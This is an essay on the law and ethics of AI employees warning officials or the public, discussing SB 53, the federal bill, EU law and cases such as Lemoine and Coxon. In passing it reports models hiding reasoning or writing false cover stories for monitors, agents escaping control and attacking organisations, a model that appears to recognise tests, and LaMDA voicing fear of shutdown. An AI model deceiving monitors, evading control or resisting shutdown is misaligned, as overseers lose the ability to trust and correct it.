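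The letter, which 394 OpenAI employees signed, is good evidence that many employees can state an opinion and keep their jobs. It also somewhat supports the company's claim that the October dismissals were not about speaking out. But Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for pressing the company about models whose reasoning nobody can read. Far fewer than 394 people had pushed for outside limits on its model designs, so the letter doesn't show how OpenAI treats people who do.

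Staff also talk to reporters. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the newest internal models could be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

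None of these people gave their names, whereas most of the July signatories did not need to hide their views. The October dismissals may have made people more cautious, but the anonymous group was also describing an unreleased model, which is riskier than signing a general appeal and would have been in July too.

### Whether specific dangers also get out

Ana could have signed the July letter without the power companies ever learning that their model failed her test. The letter shows that its signatories are worried, which is worth knowing, but it doesn't contain a failure rate, the name of a model or anything else a customer could act on.

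The Axios story is more specific. Mills reports that, according to researchers, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people who monitor them. But she doesn't report which models do this, how often, or in what tests. Readers can't check the claim, and a regulator wouldn't know which document to ask for. (How far insiders' claims about risk deserve belief is a separate question.)

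Opinions get out more easily than test results because they are harder to trace. If 1,000 employees think a model is too dangerous to release, a reporter can print that without exposing any of them. But if only six people have seen a test result, printing it makes each of them a suspect. The details most useful to the public are often the easiest to trace, and sharing them is even riskier if the company checks phones after a leak. A frightened employee may therefore speak openly about her general fears but withhold the one fact that would let someone else reduce the danger.

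Specific dangers became public in 2026, but mostly by other routes. Koch and his co-authors point out that Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in it, though this order doesn't prove that OpenAI was hiding anything. METR and Redwood were then able to reveal the scale of the attack because OpenAI had given them access. The article about Astra looks like an exception. If it was accurate, someone leaked a specific and worrying fact about a model, and the company responded with the inquiry that ended in three dismissals.

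California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' attacks. His office says the company has admitted losing control of them at least 80 times during testing but has not answered its detailed questions about what happened, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. But if the attorney general is right, four months of unusually outspoken public comment by OpenAI's staff did not give the state the details it needed.

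Employees who state their opinions openly can still help bring such details out. Coxon's resignation drew lawmakers' attention, and company leaders endorsed the idea of pacing only after hundreds of their own staff had asked for it. A lawmaker who knows that many researchers are worried has a reason to ask questions, though she may still need an insider to tell her which ones.

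## Which warnings the law protects

American law may protect an insider who tells an official about a dangerous model, but it rarely protects one who tells a reporter the same thing. European law sometimes protects both. These rules show where legislators and judges thought an employer's power to punish should end. We can ask of each rule whom it covers, which dangers count, who may receive the warning, and whether an employee can sign the protection away.

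Two laws and a bill matter most here. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is before the US Congress. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive now also applies to breaches of the EU's AI Act.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work |
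| What they may report | A danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53 | A substantial and specific danger, a breach of federal law on AI, or a security weakness | A breach of EU law in listed fields |
| To whom | Managers, some colleagues, the state attorney general and federal authorities | Managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress | The company, the authorities and, on conditions, the public |
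| Can a contract take this away? | No | No | No |

### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) protects some reports of dangers that break no law, but it sets a high threshold. The danger must result from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

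*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, whereas New York protects reports of significant harm to a single person. A cyberattack of any size wouldn't qualify either if a human told the model to carry it out.

Ana tests models, so SB 53 probably covers her, but the blackout she fears may not count. It would cost households $5 billion, but much of that might be lost work and inconvenience rather than property damage. She might do better to complain about the company's safety report. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation to the authorities. If the 5% figure is a statement about catastrophic risk, even a colleague in accounts would be protected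 in reporting it. Neither route would protect Ana if she told the power companies, who could act fastest, because they are neither officials nor her managers.

According to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts of SB 53 could have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but amendments in the first week of September 2025 restricted the protection to employees in safety roles. The amendments left out the contractors whom AI companies often hire to look for faults in their models. SB 53 doesn't mention former employees either. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, later said he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office would not say who had asked for them.

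Sunny Gandhi, whose organisation Encode AI co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He argued that if too many people qualify, more will misuse the protection, and he took seriously the companies' worries about trade secrets and bad publicity. These worries are a better reason to limit where people may report than who may report. An attorney general can keep a trade secret confidential and set aside a weak complaint, whether the report comes from a safety researcher or a contractor.

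LawAI suggests a different advantage, that people responsible for safety will make better-informed reports. This is probably true on average, but a contractor who ran a test may know more about it than a safety manager who read her summary.

SB 53 lets covered employees report a danger from a catastrophic risk, and such a risk can exist before anyone is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press therefore went too far in reporting that the law protects most warnings only after someone has been hurt. Three of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" do require actual harm, but that term determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, made the more serious complaint that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know how much damage to expect. The law requires only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists,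 but a cautious employee may still not want to risk her job on an estimate of 50 casualties.

SB 53 is stronger on the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI would have made its October dismissals anyway, because they had no access to the company's records.

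Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports, send them monthly updates and tell the directors about reports every quarter. But LawAI notes that the fine for breaking the whistleblower rules is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A large company would probably worry more about a lawsuit by the employee than about the $10,000 fine.

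### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is the company's failure to deal with a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues consider covering such dangers the bill's defining feature, because many of the gravest AI risks are not yet illegal.

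The bill also covers weaknesses that could let foreign entities steal AI technology, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about Chinese spies would therefore have been the kind of warning the bill covers.

The text published by the U.S. Congress (2025) lets people take these concerns to regulators, law enforcement, and any member or committee of Congress. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" in SB 53 includes members of Congress. The difference matters when a danger is legal, because regulators can only enforce existing rules, while legislators can propose new ones and question executives in public.

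AIWI wants Congress to strengthen the bill in several ways, including by banning the use of confidentiality or non-disparagement terms to impede reports. The bill already stops contracts from waiving an employee's protection, but such terms can still scare her out of using it. AIWI also wants the bill to protect public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

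The bill has not yet become law. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any single senator can block, as one did with a different bill (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*). The whistleblower bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500.

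Congress has little time left to pass the bill. If it doesn't pass by early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses, following the elections described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill has supporters in both parties, so it could still pass after the change in control.

### When EU law protects a public warning

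The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects contractors, shareholders, former staff and even job applicants, but it covers only reports of breaches of EU law, not of danger as such. This limit matters less for frontier AI because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that releases such a model without doing so breaks the law as well as endangering people, and an employee can report the breach.

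She can report it to the European AI Office, which supervises these developers. In November 2025 the office opened an online tool that lets people who work with a developer send reports anonymously and then exchange messages with officials. The Directive's protection against retaliation did not cover reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026, so for the tool's first eight months an employee whose report concerned only that act had to rely mainly on anonymity. A researcher in San Francisco can also use the tool, but an EU directive will do little to stop her employer from dismissing her.

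Article 15 of the Directive also protects people who make a breach public, in either of two situations:

1. The person has already reported to the authorities, either directly or after trying the company, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The authorities normally have three months, or six in justified cases.
2. The person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for instance because the damage would be irreversible. Alternatively, she reasonably believes that reporting to the authorities would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because officials are colluding with the company or someone could destroy the evidence.

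She must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that disclosing it is necessary to reveal the breach. If she meets these conditions, she is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement. In Hohfeld's terms, she has both an immunity and a claim against retaliation.

If Ana worked in Paris and her model went on sale in three weeks, she could not wait three months for an answer. She would have to rely on the second situation and argue that a 3% chance of a long blackout is an imminent or manifest danger. The word "may" in Article 15 supports this argument, but a court could still reject it.

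Article 15 also has an odd gap. It covers putting information in the public domain, so it might protect Ana if she went to a newspaper but not if she privately warned the power companies. A private warning would reveal less to attackers and competitors, and a good law would not give her a reason to go public instead.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where the Directive doesn't apply. British law has protected some disclosures to the press since 1999, provided they are reasonable and the worker is not seeking personal gain. These disclosures can be about a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law.

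### Guja and Halet

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU, can also protect public warnings. It does so under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression.

Iacob Guja ran the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. He gave a newspaper two letters, one of which showed a senior politician putting pressure on prosecutors over a case against police officers accused of mistreating detainees. The office dismissed him. In *Guja v Moldova* (2008), the court ruled that the dismissal violated his freedom of expression. It weighed six things:

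1. whether he had another effective way to raise the matter;
2. how much the public needed the information;
3. whether the information was authentic;
4. how much damage the disclosure did to his employer;
5. whether he acted in good faith; and
6. how severe the penalty was.

Raphaël Halet worked for a private accounting firm, PricewaterhouseCoopers, in Luxembourg. In 2012 he gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly tax returns of multinational companies, which a television programme used to show how such companies kept their taxes low. The practices were legal. His employer dismissed him, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. In *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023), the Strasbourg court applied the same six criteria and ruled that the fine violated his freedom of expression.

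The judges held that the public can have an interest in lawful conduct if it is reprehensible or raises a serious public debate, so a dangerous but legal AI release could qualify. They also accepted that Halet could go straight to the media, because the tax arrangements were legal and part of the firm's normal business, and complaining to his managers would have been pointless. An AI researcher could make the same argument about a release that her directors had knowingly approved.

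The court also now weighs the harm a disclosure does to clients and the public, as well as to the employer. Such harm would count against a researcher who published instructions for getting around a model's safeguards, even if the company lost nothing.

Balancing is fairer than a fixed threshold of 50 casualties, but it leaves employees less sure in advance whether they are protected. Halet lost in Luxembourg and then before a smaller panel of Strasbourg judges. He finally won by 12 votes to 5, more than ten years after he handed over the documents.

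The Convention also binds governments, not companies. Halet challenged a fine that a court had imposed. An employee dismissed by a private company must instead argue that her country's courts failed to protect her. Brigitte Heinisch, a German nurse, won such a case in 2011. Her employer had dismissed her after she accused it of neglecting the residents of its nursing home.

### Should the law protect only reports to officials?

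In the United States, neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects an AI researcher who warns the public. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when there may be imminent danger. The constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect her from a private employer, because it restrains only the government. If she speaks out, what happens to her depends mostly on the company's policy, which the company can change.

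Legislators have good reasons to prefer that employees report to officials rather than the public. An official can examine Ana's logs without showing them to criminals or competitors, and can question the company before an accusation harms anyone. Similarly, the California Legislature said it was keeping employees' reports out of public records because they may contain information that could threaten public safety. If Ana made a mistake, her report to an official will have done little harm, but the harm from a newspaper story is much harder to undo.

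This reasoning assumes that the official can act on the report. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. SB 53 therefore protects Ana when she reports a lawful danger to people who may have no power to stop it. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of such reports, but it will be anonymous and aggregated, so the power companies would not learn from it that their model failed a test.

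American law also shows that protecting public warnings is workable. In 2003, shortly after the government warned of a hijacking plot, federal air marshal Robert MacLean learned that it planned to take marshals off some long flights to save money on hotels. He complained without success to a supervisor and an inspector general's office, then told a reporter. The government dropped the plan after members of Congress protested, but it later fired MacLean. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that no law specifically prohibited his disclosure, so the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, could protect him.

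That act uses the same "substantial and specific danger" standard that Grassley's bill would extend to AI companies. But the act can protect a federal employee who tells the press, and Grassley's bill would not protect an AI researcher who did the same. Trade secrets might explain part of this difference but not all of it, since MacLean's information was also sensitive and a hijacker could have used it.

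Employees should usually warn officials first, but this does not justify leaving them unprotected if officials fail to act. Rules like Article 15 would keep most of the benefits of confidentiality, because they protect a public warning only when the official route has failed or is plainly unsuitable. Companies can object that employees will be tempted to interpret words such as "imminent" in their own favour. But an employee who gets this wrong loses her protection, so she has a strong reason to be careful.

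### Why a gap in the law doesn't settle the moral question

A disclosure can be legal and morally permissible even if the law doesn't protect the person who makes it. SB 53 doesn't stop an employer from punishing Ana for talking to a reporter, though other laws might. If none do, she has no legal claim against retaliation, but she may still have a moral one.

The history of SB 53 shows that its boundaries depend little on morality. The draft protected contractors at the beginning of September 2025, but amendments removed that protection a few days later. The bill's chief author says he can't remember the negotiation that led to the change. Contractors who tested models knew just as much after the amendments as before, and the people at risk needed their warnings just as much. If a moral right to warn depended on the statute, these contractors would have lost it when the draft was amended.

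Even carefully written laws have to draw lines that morality doesn't. A threshold of 50 casualties gives courts something definite to apply, but a danger to 49 people is nearly as strong a reason to speak. A legislature may also refuse to protect warnings to the press because it can't write a rule that protects careful warnings without also protecting careless ones. That would be a reason for caution in drafting a statute, but it wouldn't show that a careful warning is wrong or that a company may fairly punish an employee for giving one.

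The law still affects what an employee ought to do. If a competent official can receive Ana's results in confidence and act on them before the release, she has much less reason to give them to a reporter. If the law leaves her unprotected, she risks more by speaking, and this can excuse her silence when the danger is modest. The company is responsible for much of that risk, because no law requires it to dismiss her.

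## Responsibility for mistaken or exaggerated warnings

SB 53, the federal bill and the EU directive all protect an employee who had reasonable grounds for her warning, even if the danger turns out not to exist. That seems fair to someone who did her best with the evidence she had. It is less clear how to judge an employee who guessed, or one who exaggerated because she thought people would otherwise ignore her.

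### Five researchers with the same story

Suppose five researchers at five companies each tell a reporter that their company's model covertly breaks its instructions in 25% of realistic tests.

| Researcher | What she did | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Tested carefully and had a colleague repeat the work | 25% |
| Reasonably mistaken | Did the same, but a hidden fault in the scoring software misled them both | 5% |
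| Careless | Ran eight tasks, saw two failures and asked nobody | 5% |
| Exaggerating | Measured 12% carefully but said 25% so that regulators would act | 12% |
| Privately motivated | Tested carefully, but spoke up because she was about to join a competitor | 25% |

A researcher whose warning is correct has nothing to apologise for, provided she was justified in going to the press. If her warning was reasonable but mistaken, she told the public something false and may have cost her company sales. Philosophers disagree about whether she acted wrongly in that case.

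G. E. Moore thought that the rightness of an act depends on its actual consequences. On his view, an employee whose mistaken warning does more harm than good has acted wrongly, though he accepted that people can do wrong without deserving blame. Frank Jackson argued in 1991 that what someone ought to do depends on her evidence. He imagined a doctor choosing between three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. One will relieve it but not cure it. Of the other two, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. Given the facts, the best act is to prescribe the complete cure. But it would be reckless to pick between those two drugs at random, so the doctor ought to prescribe the one that brings relief.

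Jackson's view is more useful to an employee deciding whether to warn, because she has to choose before she knows all the facts. Neither philosopher would blame the reasonably mistaken researcher. But Michael Davis's theory requires the employee's beliefs to be true, so it implies that the researcher never had a duty to speak, only good reason to think she did.

The careless researcher deserves blame. If a model fails 5% of the time, eight tasks will produce two or more failures about 6% of the time by chance. She could have run another hundred tasks before calling a reporter. The mathematician William Clifford argued in "The Ethics of Belief" (1877) that people have a duty to inquire before they believe something that affects others. He imagined a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford held the owner guilty even if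 the ship arrives safely. By the same reasoning, the researcher would be equally to blame if her figure had been correct.

The shipowner resembles a manager who releases a model without testing it. The accusers in Clifford's other example are closer to whistleblowers. They are islanders who publicly accuse members of a religious group of stealing children. A commission then finds that the accused are innocent and that the accusers could easily have discovered this by investigating fairly. The accusers are sincere, but they have no right to their belief.

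How much an employee should investigate before warning the public depends on how much time there is and what another check would require. Ana has three weeks before the release, so she should repeat her experiment. Boisjoly could not have run new tests on the night before the Challenger launch.

The privately motivated researcher gave the public as good a warning as the careful researcher did. People can fairly think less of her if she would have kept quiet about the same fault at her new employer, but her motive does not make it wrong to warn them about a real danger. Hiding the job offer would wrong them, because they would want to know about it when deciding how closely to check her claims.

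The researcher who exaggerated also had good evidence of a danger, but she is to blame for lying about how large it was. Her defence is that more people will be safe if regulators act. To assess that defence, we need to know how likely a danger has to be before a warning is worthwhile.

### How likely the danger has to be

Let *p* be the probability that a disaster will happen if nobody warns. Let *B* be what a warning gains when the danger is real, and *C* what it costs when there was nothing to prevent. The expected gain is *p* × *B* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Speaking is worth it when the gain is larger, which rearranges to:

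*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If *B* is 99 and *C* is 1, the threshold is 1%. Suppose a hundred employees each warn about a different danger that has a 1% chance of being real. On average, one warning is correct and gains 99, while the other 99 lose 1 each, so the gains and losses are equal. If each danger had a 2% chance of being real, the warnings would on average gain 198 and lose 98.

If a warning is justified once the chance of disaster reaches about 1 in 100, then near that threshold about 99 of every 100 justified warnings concern disasters that would not have happened anyway. If the remaining warning works, outsiders will see a hundred warnings and no disasters, and might conclude that the employees were hysterical. The record would look the same if the employees had invented every danger, so the only way to tell whether the warnings were justified is to examine the evidence each employee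 had.

The threshold rises if people are unlikely to listen. If a warning about a real danger has a one in ten chance of working, *B* falls from 99 to 9.9 and the threshold becomes about 9%. *C* should include harm to the company, to colleagues and to anyone a leaked detail endangers. An employee who would also break a promise of confidentiality needs a probability clearly above the threshold.

This rule is compatible with Clifford's duty of inquiry. Ana needs enough evidence to believe that the chance of a blackout is at least 1%, not that a blackout will happen. She still has to investigate and have good evidence for that belief, much as De George wanted evidence that would convince an impartial observer.

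The threshold rules out almost no warnings about a danger such as human extinction. If *B* is a million times *C*, a warning is worthwhile at a probability of about one in a million, and nearly anyone can imagine a disaster that likely. The quality of the evidence therefore matters more in such cases.

### Why a low threshold does not excuse exaggeration

Someone who believes there is a 3% chance of disaster may worry that officials will treat 3% as zero. She could be tempted to say 30% and to argue that the stakes justify the exaggeration.

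The 1% threshold doesn't justify her lie, because it applies only to the choice between speaking and staying silent. Her honest estimate of 3% is already above it, so she can speak without exaggerating. To defend the lie, she would have to show that it does more good than an honest warning.

An exaggerated warning often does less good than an accurate one, because the people who hear it use it to make their own decisions. Suppose a hospital can spend $1 million on extra generators, which would prevent $10 million of harm in a long blackout. The purchase is worthwhile if the chance of such a blackout is above 10%. An employee believes the chance is 3%, which makes the expected benefit only $300,000. If she says 30%, the hospital will buy the generators with money it could have spent on nurses. She was right to warn the hospital, but by exaggerating the risk she made it worse off in expectation.

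Exaggeration also works only while most AI researchers tell the truth, because listeners discount warnings they expect to be exaggerated. If listeners learn that researchers multiply their estimates by ten, they will divide by ten, and a researcher who honestly reports a 10% risk will be taken to mean 1%.

Exaggeration is also objectionable apart from its consequences. An employee who warns the public may be accused of appointing herself judge, and her best answer is that she leaves other people to decide what to do. She cannot say this if she gives them a false number to get the decision she wants, because she has then made the decision for them.

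Her worry about officials can still be justified, since many people ignore small probabilities. She can explain that about three in a hundred releases like this one would cause a long blackout, each costing $5 billion. This may not persuade anyone. But even someone who thinks lying is permissible when enough lives depend on it should count the chance that someone discovers the lie, since the company could then use it to discredit everything true she said.

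### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Sincere warnings about harms that never happen may also make people less willing to respond to later warnings. If this adds another 1 to *C* in the example, the threshold roughly doubles, to 2%. Tornado warnings in the United States provide some of the best evidence about this "cry wolf" effect, because about three in four are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths.

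Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found instead that a county's false-alarm record did not predict whether its residents took protective action such as sheltering. In 2016 they surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states and matched their answers to the record of warnings in each person's county over the previous five years. Respondents overestimated the warnings' accuracy. Those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves.

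Casualty figures reflect what people actually did, whereas survey respondents may misremember their behaviour or describe it too favourably. However, areas with many false alarms could be more dangerous for some reason that Simmons and Sutter did not account for. An effect would also have been hard to detect in the survey because the south-eastern counties had similarly poor records. On average, nearly 90% of their warnings had been false, and about 30% of respondents lived where every warning had been false.

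Other research is just as divided. Lim and colleagues cite a survey of 804 people in which a county's actual false-alarm record did predict protective action, and a study of winter weather in which fewer false alarms made no significant difference. They also cite evidence that people lose trust in forecasters after both missed tornadoes and false alarms. Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who has studied the cry-wolf effect, told Nautilus only that much research "hints" that people become more reluctant to respond after false alarms.

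These findings transfer poorly to AI. One agency issues tornado warnings, and people usually know within the hour whether it was right. Warnings about AI come from many people who disagree with one another, and nobody may ever learn whether a given model would have caused a disaster. Sheltering takes a few minutes, whereas delaying a model can cost a company a lot of money, so the company has a reason to publicize failed predictions. People who live in tornado country have also seen what a tornado does, which may keep them alert after several false alarms. These differences suggest that false alarms about AI could do more damage than false alarms about the weather. But listeners might also judge each AI warning separately, which they can't do with a siren.

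An employee should assume that a false alarm does some harm to others who warn the public, though the extent of that harm is unknown. She can probably reduce it by being open about what went wrong. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) advises that agencies can reduce scepticism and build trust by being transparent, though its advice concerns natural hazards.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, told the Washington Post that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, or able to perceive or feel things. According to Fortune (2022), he had first presented his evidence to Google, where a vice-president and the head of responsible innovation rejected it. Cabral (2022), in *Google fires software engineer Blake Lemoine*, reported that the company dismissed him in July for breaking its confidentiality rules. Google called his claims "wholly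 unfounded" and said it had spent many months trying to explain this to him.

Lemoine's case is a clear example of a poor inference from an accurate observation, although he was concerned more about the chatbot's rights than about public safety, and chatbots have changed a great deal since. LaMDA did write that it had a deep fear of being turned off, which would be "exactly like death", and Lemoine inferred that it was afraid. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whom Google had dismissed earlier, answered that such systems model how people express their intentions, according to Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*.

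A numerical example illustrates her point. A chatbot that has learned from human writing will often write about fearing death, whether or not it feels anything. Suppose the chance of LaMDA doing so in these conversations was 90% if it was sentient and 80% if it wasn't. Someone who had put the chance of sentience at 1% should then raise it to only about 1.1%. Lemoine could have looked for better evidence by asking LaMDA to explain why it was *not* sentient. If it had argued that side just as fluently, he would have learned that its claims to be sentient were weak evidence.

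Lemoine was more careful about disclosure. In the introduction to his transcript, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022), he explained that he and a collaborator had combined several sessions and edited their own prompts, but never LaMDA's replies. Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient* reported that the copy that reached the Washington Post also noted this editing. Because he disclosed the editing, he did not deceive anyone, but the transcript was still weaker evidence, since readers could not see exactly which question had produced which answer.

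Lemoine also corrected a report that he had hired a lawyer for LaMDA. He said he had only introduced the lawyer to LaMDA, and that the chatbot had done the hiring (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). His correction still treated LaMDA as a person, an inference that was widely disputed.

He seems to have been sincere, and he acknowledged that his hypotheses had yet to withstand scientific scrutiny. Of the five researchers, he most resembles the careless one, though unlike her, he consulted other people. Google had an obvious interest in denying his claim, so he was entitled to doubt its answer. But when independent experts gave much the same answer, he had less excuse for not testing his claim.

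### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic after four months there. He had trained models for three years, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026).

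Some of the post's claims are better supported than others. Coxon could report first-hand what his colleagues believed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, also confirmed some of his assertions, as Fortune (2026) reported. But the phrase "the people building AI" suggests that nearly all of them share Coxon's view. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and author of the newsletter Interconnects, thinks a substantial group at these companies do, but he isn't sure they are a majority.

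Coxon also wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. The next day he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but was worried that it would have to cut corners in future. He may have meant that taking part in the race is itself irresponsible, which would make the two statements consistent. But many people who read only the post must have assumed he had witnessed misconduct at Anthropic, so he should have included the qualification there.

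The same is true of his statement to CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him explaining that he feared systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. This is a forecast, and experts dispute it. Lambert argues that AI will remain much better at some kinds of work than others, and that people and organisations will continue to limit how fast it improves.

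Forlini criticised the post as vague and unproven, and wanted screenshots, emails or examples of managers ignoring a danger. Taylor Lorenz, a technology journalist, accused Coxon of "fomenting fear" without providing evidence that would let anyone correct the negligence he alleged. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle, because he had revealed no specific wrongdoing.

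These criticisms apply mainly to the charge of irresponsibility. Anyone who accuses a company of negligence should be able to say what it neglected. But no email could prove a forecast about systems that don't exist yet, and the documents Forlini wanted would probably have been confidential. Krietzberg is right that Coxon described no particular misconduct. But whistleblowing can also reveal a danger, and Coxon did tell outsiders how worried his colleagues were in private. In November he was more specific, saying that Anthropic should refuse to build AI that improves itself and accusing it of planning to start as early as next year.

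Some sceptics suspect a commercial motive whenever AI companies talk about extinction, because such talk makes their products sound all-powerful, according to another Fortune article (2026). Coxon had a good answer to this as far as Anthropic was concerned, because he had resigned two months before any of his equity would have vested and so no longer gained if investors were impressed.

He told Axios that he still had equity in OpenAI. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reported that at Stanford University in November, he called this stake "blood money" and said he had kept it because he liked money. After people mocked him online, he promised to donate its full value to AI safety organisations. The episode embarrassed him but is little evidence of whether he was right. Someone who wants OpenAI's shares to rise would be unwise to demand that the company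 slow down. The stake gave him more reason to keep quiet than to speak, and readers could take it into account because he had disclosed it.

Lambert accepts that Coxon was sincere, though he thinks Coxon planned the publicity by giving the Wall Street Journal an exclusive story in advance. Planning publicity is not dishonest, because a warning does no good if nobody hears it. Coxon's fault was mixing what he had seen with what he feared, and separating them only afterwards in interviews. Nobody yet knows whether his forecast is mistaken.

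### What to make of a 10% chance of extinction

Hubinger added a number to Coxon's warning, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The Standard reported that Mikita Balesni of OpenAI gave the same figure in a post two days later.

These statements are less precise than they look. "More than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%. Balesni gave no time frame. Hubinger's ten years end in 2036, while Coxon wrote about the end of this decade. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, a little over 4% would fall before the end of 2030, so someone who agreed with Hubinger's number might reasonably consider extinction by Coxon's deadline alarming but unlikely. Hubinger was fair in calling Coxon correct, because Coxon had written only that AI "could" kill everyone by then, and "could" fits almost any probability.

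The estimates also can't be based on past cases, because there are none. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, considers extinction too improbable to be worth discussing, and thinks that people at these companies, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgement. He grants that many of them predicted AI progress better than he did, but points out that this doesn't make their next forecast right. Colleagues who talk every day also tend to share their mistakes, so ten worried researchers at one company are weaker evidence than ten who reached the same view separately.

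Insiders know things that bear on the estimate. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. This is more useful to the public than his percentage, because he is in a good position to know it and a lawmaker could ask the company about it.

Waiting will not settle who was right. Suppose someone finds two estimates of the risk of a deadly AI disaster in the next ten years, 10% and 0.1%, equally credible. If no such disaster has happened by 2036, her confidence in the higher estimate should fall only from 50% to about 47%, because that estimate also implied that a disaster was unlikely.

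Uncertainty about an estimate is not a reason to keep it private. If a risk above 1% justifies a warning, the warning is worthwhile whether the true risk is 2% or 10%. The difference matters more to a government choosing between inspecting AI companies and banning new models, so researchers who privately estimate the risk at 3% should not publicly put it at 10%.

### What a warner owes her listeners

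Lemoine and Coxon both had trouble inferring their conclusions from what they had observed. Ana could help a reporter by explaining her reasoning in order. She observed two failure rates, concludes that the official one does not hold for ordinary use, suspects that the model recognises tests, and fears a long blackout. A reader who rejects the last step can still accept the earlier ones.

An employee who warns the public should state how confident she is, over what period, and what would change her mind. "The model could cause a blackout" is true at almost any probability. "I think there is a 3% chance this year, and I would lower it if an outside expert couldn't reproduce my test result" gives people something to check. If she can't honestly give a number, she should say so and describe the evidence instead.

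An employee who warns the public should disclose any interests a reasonable listener would want to know about, such as shares, a job offer from a rival or a quarrel with her manager. People who answer her should do the same. In his critique of the extinction debate, Lambert mentions that he supports openly available models, which governments might restrict if the public became frightened. Readers are right to want to know this, although it doesn't refute his argument.

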